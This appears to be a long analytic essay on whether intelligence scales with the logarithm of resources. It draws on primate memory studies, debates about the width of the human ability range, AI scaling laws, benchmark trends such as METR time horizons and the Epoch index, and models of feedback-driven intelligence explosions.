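Cantlon and Piantadosi think that the cultural explanation leaves out how human minds changed. Many theories propose one special human ability, such as grammar, imitation or understanding what others believe. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue instead that humans can store more information than other animals, and pass more of it between memory, attention and learning. They support this by comparing performance on simple tasks.

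| Task | Other primates | People |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to pick the odd object out of three: attempts needed to reach 90 percent correct | Chimpanzees 2,208; monkeys 3,508 | Children aged 3 to 5, 203; aged 6, 96 |
| Learning to tell sequences apart: attempts needed to reach 90 percent correct | Macaques 400 | 30 |
| Repeating a series of locations: longest series done better than chance | Baboons 3 or 4 | 6 |
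| Learning pictures | Baboons 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years | More than 2,500 in five hours |

An evolved skill for grammar or cooperation wouldn't obviously help with choosing among wooden blocks, so these results favour a general difference. However, even the youngest children in the table had spent years learning language and playing games with adults, so some of their advantage may come from culture. The gap can also be small. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could remember the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people. With six, chimpanzees were right 65 percent of the time and people 80 percent.

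Researchers came closer to controlling for culture when they raised a bonobo and a child with similar experience of language and tested both for nine months, starting at the age of two. The child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning (words or parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced. He could tell a request to put water in the Coke from a request to put Coke in the water, so he was using word order. He had more trouble with requests to hand over two things at once, even though their grammar is simple, which suggests that memory was at least part of the problem. The study included only one bonobo and one child, so it can't rule out a specifically human ability for grammar.

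Cantlon and Piantadosi also show how a small increase in capacity can make a new kind of thinking possible. A learner who can hold only three items in mind might see A, B, A. The learner needs a fourth item, B, to see that the pair AB repeats. In their computer model, learners with room for fewer than four or five items could do little better than memorise what they saw. With more room, they began to find rules they could apply to longer sequences. Similar limits could affect analogies, sentences and tools made with other tools.

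If this is right, evolution did not need a special new ability to produce human thought. But it makes some jumps more likely, because a gradual increase in memory can suddenly make a whole class of problems solvable. Scores on a test of only such problems would then show a threshold, even if the number of items remembered rose steadily.

Cantlon and Piantadosi expect denser brains to bring exponential increases in capacity, but they give no measured curve of capacity against the number of neurons, and they acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly. They cite an estimate that people have 50 times the memory capacity of baboons. Humans have fewer than ten times as many cortical neurons as baboons, so memory capacity would have grown faster than the number of neurons, rather than with its logarithm. This is some evidence that capacity rises steeply with the number of neurons,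 but the estimate is rough, and memory is only one part of intelligence.

### How wide the human range is

The gap between apes and humans also affects how we see differences among people. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws a scale that runs from a mouse to a chimpanzee, then to the "village idiot" and Einstein, who are almost next to each other, and continues far beyond them. He argues that the two people's brains have the same parts with only small adjustments, while any person's brain differs much more in design from a chimpanzee's. If AI follows this scale, it could go from matching the least able person to matching the most able very quickly. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far to the right.

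Yudkowsky is comparing designs, but Hofstadter may have been thinking about what people can do. Grace argues that similar designs need not perform similarly. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look almost the same. Some go hundreds of miles an hour, and others barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing a broken rocket car might take an afternoon, but someone whose best home-made car is just as slow could be centuries away from building a fast one.

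Harmful mutations could impair brains as the broken tanks impair the cars. New mutations keep appearing, so people would vary in ability even if the basic design were very hard to improve. We therefore can't infer much from human variation about how quickly AI developers could cross the same range of ability. Grace's argument is convincing on this point, but it doesn't show how wide the range is.

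In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander considers her explanation and several others. He thinks mutations may explain why people differ, but not why those differences are large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person.

Alexander also considers whether people do tasks like chess with brains that evolved for something else. He compares this to a child whose powerful computer runs only the game Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of blocks inside it. A strong chess player may have found a way to use more of the brain's power directly. If so, small differences between brains could produce large differences in chess skill. But he doubts that this is the whole explanation, because people also vary widely at driving, even though it relies on vision and movement, which brains did evolve for.

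A machine's abilities might also be far above people's in some respects and far below in others, with an average that happens to fall in the human range. Alexander found it surprising that this should happen so often. A reader replied that people mostly hold contests between humans and machines in fields where both have a chance, and not in tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

Finally, Alexander suggests that humans may be so far beyond other animals that even a small part of that distance is large. On an invented scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the least able person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. People would then span 150 points, compared with the 10 points between a mouse and a chimpanzee.

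He uses brain size as a rough check. In one sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees' range from 275 to 500. The men's range spans 450 cubic centimetres, not much less than the gap of 550 between the smallest man's brain and the largest chimpanzee's. But the logarithmic claim implies that equal ratios matter, and by that measure the men's range covers about half a doubling, while the gap covers slightly more than one. Neither comparison shows how far apart humans and chimpanzees are in ability, because brain volume explains so little of the variation in people's IQ.

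If the human range is very wide, an AI improving at a steady rate would take a long time to cross it, as chess programs did. But Alexander points out that evolution would then have produced an enormous increase in intelligence within a few million years. This is less reassuring, because it suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once a brain has the right basic design.

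## Computing power and measured ability in AI systems

AI offers the cleanest test of the logarithmic claim because developers can train one model design with ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much computing power and give every version the same tests. Nobody can run a similar experiment on apes by breeding a series with ever larger brains to see how much intelligence each increase adds.

Sam Altman claims in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of what developers put into it. He mainly means training data and computing power, including the computing power a model uses when it answers. He adds that developers can keep buying predictable gains, and that scaling laws have predicted those gains accurately over many orders of magnitude. However, scaling laws predict something narrower than intelligence.

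### What scaling laws measure

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that typically gives the right word a probability of 0.25 percent has a loss of about 6, and one that typically gives it 5 percent has a loss of about 3.

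In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that the loss falls as a power law in computing power, with an exponent of only about 0.05. The philosopher Toby Ord turned this result around in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, which gives

accuracy = constant × C^(1/20)

where C is computing power. Doubling the accuracy takes 2^20 times as much computing power, or about a million times. In the OpenAI data, the loss did fall from 6 to 3 as computing power rose about a millionfold. By the same method, doubling accuracy takes about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Ord remarks that computer scientists would normally call a problem with such costs intractable.

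These numbers depend heavily on the measure, though. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, accuracy as Ord defines it doubles, but the probability the model typically assigns to the right word rises twentyfold.

Some of the loss is also impossible to remove, because some text, such as the name a novelist picks for a character, can't be predicted with certainty. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated this minimum loss, or floor, at about 1.69. By their formula, halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the computing power, if developers increase model size and data together in the best proportion. Ord notes that the curve in Hoffmann's paper bends away from a power law and takes this as a sign of even worse returns, but a floor alone would produce such a bend. With a floor of 1.69, accuracy as Ord measures it can never exceed 0.59.

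Ord cites estimates that computing power for the largest models had grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Effective compute therefore grew about twelvefold a year. He thinks better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for each step in ability without changing how fast that requirement rises from one step to the next.

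Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that don't fit this description because they help more in larger training runs. In his invented example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Such techniques would make returns to scale better than Ord's formula implies. They also make effective compute an inconsistent unit, because the same technique counts as a different amount of it in different runs.

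### Whether the data favour a logarithm or a power law

The table compares Ord's power law with a logarithm that agrees with it at the start and after six tenfold increases in computing power.

| Tenfold increases | Accuracy under the power law | Accuracy under the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 3.98 | 2.99 |
| 18 | 7.94 | 3.99 |

Over the first six tenfold increases in computing power, the curves differ by at most about 6 percent. That difference is large enough to detect in loss, because repeated training runs of the same design usually end with losses within about 1 percent of each other. Over this range the loss data favour a power law, probably with a floor. A loss that fell in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power would also soon reach impossible values. At half a point per tenfold increase, it would fall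 from 3 to zero after six more increases.

Over a hundredfold range, the two curves would differ by less than 1 percent, too little for a study to tell them apart. Tests of ability usually cover a narrow range like this and are much noisier. OpenAI's 2024 charts for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, show its accuracy on a mathematics competition for strong high school students rising in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power, whether spent on training or on answering. Ord reads the charts as showing logarithmic returns, and they fit that reading. But the competition has only 15 problems, so one more correct answer adds nearly 7 percentage points. The line also has to bend before it reaches 100 percent.

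Altman's formula therefore summarizes many test results fairly well over limited ranges, but it describes loss poorly. It also requires a scale with equal steps, and Brock (2026) objects in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has shown that intelligence has such a scale.

Even without a scale of equal steps, we can measure how much computing power noticeable improvements have taken. GPT-3 was plainly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was plainly better than GPT-3. According to Ord, each newer model took about 70 times as much computing power as the one before it.

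### Converting computing power into IQ points

The 2026 LessWrong post that took S-shaped curves of test scores as support for the logarithmic claim also tries to estimate how many IQ points a tenfold increase in computing power corresponds to. It compares how models and people go from failing at a task to doing it reliably.

AI models' success rate on a typical test rises from below 10 percent to above 90 percent in 6 to 24 months as new models improve. The post estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so this rise takes 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude more effective compute, and about one on average. People's success rate on a single IQ test question rises from 10 to 90 percent over a range of 25 to 70 or more IQ points, and the post takes 50 as typical. If both rises represent the same gain in ability, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ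 points, with the author giving a range of 25 to 100.

At 50 points per order of magnitude, going from IQ 100 to 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude (900 ÷ 50). According to the post's guess, better chips could supply about five of these before reaching physical limits on heat, and better algorithms could supply about five more.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams that many people have taken. GPT-4 scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on the American law school admission test, but only 0.5 higher on the SAT. Redwood estimates the overall gain at about one standard deviation, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The table converts this and other estimates into IQ points, at 15 points per standard deviation.

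| Basis of the estimate | IQ points per order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude from IQ 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 15 | 60 |
| AI scores on an unpublished IQ test, 2024 to 2026 | 15 to 20 | 45 to 60 |
| Width of the S-shaped curves | 25 to 100 | 9 to 36 |
| AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go | 30 to 60 | 15 to 30 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 30 to 90 | 10 to 30 |

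Redwood Research supplied the estimates for exams, Go and brain size, and stresses how uncertain they are. The unpublished IQ test comes from the TrackingAI project, whose scores for leading models rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026. The LessWrong author treats that rise as a lower bound because models find some questions much easier than people do and others much harder, so their average over a whole test rises slowly. That is a reasonable explanation of the low number, but it also weakens the conversion, because the two groups don't share a scale if questions that are easy for people can be hard for models.

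An IQ of 1,000 has no agreed meaning either, since it would be 60 standard deviations above the average, far beyond any rank a person could hold. In a later discussion, the author accepted that the analogy with IQ was unjustified, because the most widely used tests force scores onto a bell curve or define them as ratios. The author still thinks a logarithmic scale is the most useful for AI.

One commenter objected that test design produces the S-shaped curves. Test makers don't publish tests that models already pass, and they choose questions hard enough to keep a test useful for a while. Scores on a fixed test then have to flatten as they near the maximum. If AI improved twice as fast, test makers would write harder tests, and the curves would look much the same. The author replied that the curves are symmetrical and similar in width only on a logarithmic scale of computing power, so that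 scale gives the simplest description.

The objection seems right about whole tests, since the range a test covers depends on its mix of questions. It is weaker for single questions, whose range can't be widened by adding harder ones. The post suggests giving the same unpublished questions to people and to models trained with different amounts of effective compute, then comparing how quickly success rises in each group. Its author found no one who had done this properly.

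Even that experiment could not show whether ability grows logarithmically or as a power law, because item response theory fits the same curves equally well with a unit of ability that gives logarithmic growth as with one that gives a power law.

Another commenter pointed out that small models do better than the conversion predicts. Companies often make small models by distillation, training them to imitate larger ones. A model with half as many parameters should have about a quarter of the training compute, so at 50 IQ points per order of magnitude it would score 30 points lower. The commenter saw no gap that large. On TrackingAI's unpublished test, the larger of two Claude models scored 130 and the smaller 113.

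The author answered that a distilled model learns more from each example because it sees the probabilities its teacher gave to every possible next word. Its developers can also concentrate on the skills that customers want. This reply is convincing, but it means that we can't measure the compute behind a small model's ability by its own training alone, since the teacher's training contributed too.

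Distillation is also one reason prices fall quickly. Altman estimated that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. A graph of ability against money spent therefore shifts every few months, and a comparison of models from different years mixes the effects of higher spending and better methods.

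### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Loss falls smoothly, but particular abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, which they called "emergent". For example, GPT-3's scores on arithmetic such as adding three-digit numbers stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computing power, then rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters.

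Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. The invented example below shows how such a rule can make steady progress look sudden. The problem has ten steps, and each model makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

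| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting one step right | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.6% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 78% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its arithmetic scores rose gradually with model size. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly, just by scoring them more strictly.

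Later research has found that scoring doesn't fully explain sudden jumps in ability. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tests, models do no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain level, even with more forgiving scores. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same small models from different random starting points. On some tasks, most copies either learned the skill or failed to, and larger models were more likely to learn it. Developers who train only one model of each size would see a jump, even though the odds of learning the skill rose gradually with size.

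Some jumps can also be predicted. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that small models acquire an ability earlier when given extra training on the task, and they used this to predict when larger models would acquire it without extra training. Their predictions worked for models trained with up to four times the computing power.

Strict scoring isn't always misleading, because a computer program with one wrong line may be useless. The jump from 0.6 to 35 percent in the table would matter a great deal to someone who needed the whole answer to be correct.

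According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best systems made no measurable progress on precision robot tasks from August 2025 to August 2026, and then the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold in three months. But during those three months, general-purpose language models took the top two places from dedicated robot controllers. Because the kind of system changed, the jump doesn't show that a small increase in computing power produced a large gain.

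### One trend on two scales

Two widely used measures of AI progress show very different progress over the same years. The research group Epoch AI publishes one of them, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single number using the method of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI originally fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and in its November newsletter it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174.

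The evaluation organisation METR publishes the other measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon of the best model was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table shows what both trends would look like over 18 months at these rates, starting from a horizon of one hour.

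| Months | 0 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 14.4 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (hours) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Index points gained | 0 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 16.8 | 21 |

The time horizon grows by one hour in the first 3.6 months and by 16 hours in the last 3.6, while the index gains 4.2 points in both periods. Neither scale is more correct, but they imply different returns to computing power. If effective compute still grows about twelvefold a year, the index gains about 13 points for every tenfold increase in compute, which is logarithmic growth. On the same assumption, the time horizon rises almost in proportion to effective compute, because it grows about tenfold a year.

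Returns look somewhat lower when measured against actual training compute. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* found that ten times the computing power went with about five times the task length. A model's release date predicted its task length better than its training compute did, presumably because algorithms improve over time. The fivefold increase therefore includes some gains from better algorithms.

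The index does not rise in a perfectly straight line. Anthropic's models, for example, have gained points about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Epoch AI's scores can also change as new results come in. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 by November.

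Lee also shows that the ranking changes with the subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Time horizons depend on the choice of tasks too. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, because an error that affects all horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to more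 skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would be growing faster than reported.

A more serious doubt is that the trend may not hold outside tests with checkable answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at a success rate of 80 percent, horizons extrapolated from index scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, ability in real work would only lag behind ability on the tests by five doublings, or about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that ability in real work is growing more slowly than ability on the tests.

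Other results support him. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave tasks from Epoch AI's work to six models, including the two with the highest index scores. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

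### How long AI took to cross the human range

If the village idiot is almost next to Einstein, as in Yudkowsky's diagram, AI should cross the human range quickly. In board games it took decades. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects the cases:

| Skill | Progress | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | From a rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion | About 40 years |
| Checkers | From challenging a respectable amateur in 1952 to beating the second-highest-rated player ever in 1994 | About 40 years |
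| Go | Most of the range from beginner to top professional | About 25 years |
| Jeopardy!, a television quiz | From the lower end of champion level to beating the best champion | 2 or 3 years |

The quiz covers only the top of the human range, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range would have taken at least ten years. Most of the well-documented cases are board games, so they may be a poor guide to other skills.

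Language models have since crossed much of the range far more quickly. OpenAI placed GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at the 11th percentile of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces. That December it announced o3, which outperformed more than 99 percent of them. Mathematics took longer. In 2021 a version of GPT-3 specially trained on school word problems still got about two thirds of them wrong, and in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

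Part of the difference comes from how fast the input grew. If the computing power available to chess programs doubled every two years, it doubled 20 times in 40 years, and the programs gained an average of 75 rating points per doubling. Some of that gain came from better algorithms. At twelvefold growth a year, effective compute doubles 20 times in less than six years. An AI system can therefore cross the human range much faster than chess programs did, even if the range is just as wide.

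In programming, though, the range also seems to have taken fewer doublings. OpenAI's o1-preview had a Codeforces rating of 1258, and o3 had 2727. Redwood Research estimates that the steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 each took about ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning. Together that is nearly seven doublings, or about 220 rating points per doubling. The comparison with 75 points per doubling in chess is only rough, because the Codeforces figure leaves out the computing power that trained the underlying language model, and because Codeforces and chess ratings come from different groups of players.

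## Whether diminishing returns rule out a rapid rise

Even if the logarithmic claim is right, a small gain in intelligence could let AI do far more than before and so change the world abruptly. Progress could also speed up if AI systems helped produce the chips and algorithms that make the next systems more intelligent.

### What very able people achieve

Researchers can find out what difference extra intelligence makes by following people who already have a lot of it. For decades, the psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow have tracked Americans who scored far above their age group on a college admission test at about 13. In 2005 they and Jonathan Wai reported on 1,975 people from the top 1 percent. Even within this group, those who scored higher at 13 had more doctorates, more patents and more tenured jobs at leading universities 20 years later.

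Later studies by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues allow a rough comparison between levels of ability. In two groups from the top 1 in 10,000, 7.5 and 4.3 percent had tenure at a research university by about age 40. In a group from the top 1 percent, 4.1 percent had it by about 50. The groups grew up at different times and places, so we can't use these numbers to plot achievement against ability, but they don't suggest that achievement increases enormously at the highest levels.

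In 2021 Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris tested whether the relation between ability and life outcomes was curved, using data on 48,558 people from four long-running American and British studies. Higher ability scores in youth mostly went with better education, jobs and health, and the relation was close to a straight line. Allowing for a curve explained only another 0.1 percent of the variation in outcomes on average. They found no level above which more ability stopped helping, although a sample of that size would include only about 65 people with an IQ above 145.

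These studies contradict the idea that extra intelligence becomes useless, but they don't support Altman's claim in *Three Observations* that the value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". Because of this claim, he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. If intelligence is also the logarithm of resources, his claim implies that each doubling of investment would eventually multiply value by more than the last one did, but he offers no measurements of this.

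Human careers are a limited test of his claim, though. Universities have a fixed number of tenured jobs, so success depends partly on being more able than the other candidates. Inventors also keep only part of the value of their inventions. And nobody can copy an able person, whereas Altman imagines a million AI agents, each able to do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience can do. If a small improvement made such an agent good enough to employ, every copy would become good enough at once.

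### Reliability and long tasks

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can complete if one error spoils the whole task:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

Here p is the chance of getting each step right, s is the required chance of finishing and H is the number of steps. With s set at 50 percent, the formula gives these lengths:

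| Chance of getting each step right | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent makes tasks ten times as long feasible, but it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

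But the error rate also fell tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Task length grows about as fast as errors shrink, so its growth depends on how much computing power it takes to reduce errors. If a tenfold reduction took a thousand times the computing power, task length would follow a power law with diminishing returns, growing only 26 percent with each doubling of computing power.

The formula also assumes that a model is equally reliable at every step and never corrects itself. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The models only had to look up each number and add it. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error within 15 steps. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per step, it would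 have taken 69 steps to reach that point.

Part of the reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers put wrong totals in the record of a model's earlier answers, its later answers got worse. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. In a version of the test with a single long request, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed at four. A change in how models work can therefore increase the length of the tasks they can complete far more than a small gain in single-step accuracy would suggest.

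Even an infinite task length would not mean infinite intelligence. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it would mean only that a system never fails at the kind of task on the test. The system might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

### Four kinds of feedback

If intelligence is I = ln C, where C is effective compute, it rises by 1 each time C grows 2.72-fold. The speed at which intelligence rises is then I′ = C′ ÷ C, where C′ is the speed at which C grows. This ratio is C's percentage growth rate, so what happens to intelligence when AI helps to improve AI depends on how that rate changes.

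If C grows at a constant rate, intelligence rises in a straight line. This is what logarithmic returns imply without feedback.

If more intelligent systems make C grow faster in proportion to their intelligence, then C′ = I × C, and so I′ = I. Intelligence then grows exponentially, even though each doubling of C still adds the same amount to intelligence.

If C′ = C^(1+a), with a above zero, then I′ = C^a. Each increase in C raises C's percentage growth rate, and both C and I become infinite in a finite time. If instead C′ = C^(1−b), with b between 0 and 1, then I′ = 1 ÷ C^b. The percentage growth rate falls as C grows, so intelligence rises more and more slowly.

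The table shows all four cases with a and b both set to 0.5. I added constants so that intelligence starts at 1 and initially rises by 1 a year in every row.

| Growth of C | Start | 1 year | 1.9 years | 1.99 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| I × C | 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 148 |
| C^(1+a) | 1 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 11.6 | Infinite after 2 years |
| C^(1−b) | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

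All four rows have logarithmic returns, so they can't by themselves rule out a rapid rise. Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle" also has logarithmic returns, but feedback is much stronger if a more intelligent AI raises the growth rate of C instead of adding a small fixed amount.

Whether that happens depends on whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each later one needs twice as much work as the one before. If every improvement also triples the speed of research, the second takes 8 months and the third a little over 5, and infinitely many would take 3 years in all. If every improvement makes research only 1.5 times as fast, the second takes 16 months and the third about 21.

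### The time each round takes

The equations assume that every gain in ability speeds up research immediately. In practice, someone has to design, train and test the next system before it can help. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that intelligence can't become infinite in a finite time if the generation time stays above some minimum greater than zero. Any finite period then contains only a finite number of cycles, and each adds a finite amount.

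Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose C starts at 2 and each round adds C². If the feedback acted continuously, C would become infinite in a finite time. With rounds of fixed length, C goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The natural logarithms of these numbers are about 0.7, 1.8, 3.7, 7.5 and 15, so intelligence, measured as the logarithm of C, soon roughly doubles with each round, which is exponential growth.

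Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If computers do the research that makes computers faster, the first doubling of speed might take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take four years. If generation times shrink more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of the first and so on, their total has no limit.

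Ord doubts that developers can shorten every cycle indefinitely. Replacing the current technology for making chips takes decades, and developing better training methods takes months. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software through which it uses its tools, but he expects those gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as machines replaced people in research, settle into a faster exponential and then level off. If A, his measure of progress, is effective compute, and intelligence grows with its logarithm, intelligence would rise along a steeper straight line during the period of faster exponential growth.

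The choice of scale matters less for infinite growth than for slower growth. If C becomes infinite, its logarithm does too, but exponential growth in C looks explosive on a linear scale and steady on a logarithmic one.

Many models of feedback avoid this problem by measuring how much AI labour costs instead of how intelligent the AI is. Ord says these models describe an explosion of labour, in which the number of AI researchers of a given ability keeps growing. He adds that even unlimited effective compute might not make current systems good at work whose quality can't be checked automatically.

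### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether better software could keep accelerating AI progress if the numbers of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. The model uses two measures instead of intelligence. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

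For a rapid rise, AI must quickly become both cheaper to run and able to do a larger share of research tasks. If AI becomes a thousand times cheaper to run but people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, the rest of the work will have to wait for them. If AI can do nearly every task but gets no cheaper, the same chips run the same number of AI researchers, and their progress slows as new ideas get harder to find.

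For each measure, Tadepalli calculates the return on doubling the total research effort so far. A return above 1 means that each round of research yields more than enough to support the next. In the data, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. Capability is measured by how much research the tasks still left to humans would allow, and its return, counted in doublings of that amount, is 3.45.

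Of the four cases, C^(1+a) applies when returns on both measures are above 1. If the lower return is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is below 1, growth follows C^(1−b). If research effort had grown only 10% faster than Tadepalli assumes, the efficiency return would be 0.97, and the model would predict a slowdown instead of an explosion.

Tadepalli therefore ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain number from a range of published estimates. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. No explosion happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest gains had one.

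The capability estimate depends on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Given the spread of task lengths, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 percent of the work that people still do. That figure is probably too high, because METR's tasks mostly have checkable answers and Naam found that AI's ability in real work was falling further behind its ability on tasks like these. However, the capability return could fall by two thirds and still be above 1.

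### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers need to train models and test ideas. Whitfill and Wu investigated whether more thinking can replace that computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A growing number of AI researchers can keep speeding up progress if careful design can make up for fewer experiments, but if every good idea needs a large experiment, most of the extra researchers will be waiting for chips.

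Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From the size of this shift, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Anything above 1 means staff and computing power can replace each other fairly easily, so an intelligence explosion would be possible.

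Whitfill and Wu then assumed that experiments have to keep pace with the size of the largest models. Computing power got cheaper, but the price of a single experiment of that size rose faster than wages. On this assumption the elasticity was about zero, so adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments. Progress could then explode only if better algorithms made further ideas easier to find, which they consider implausible.

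The data can't settle which assumption is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and for lack of better information, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They also assumed that researchers' ability to predict the results of large experiments from small ones stays constant. If AI systems became better at this than people, they would need fewer large experiments.

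### Steeply falling returns and physical limits

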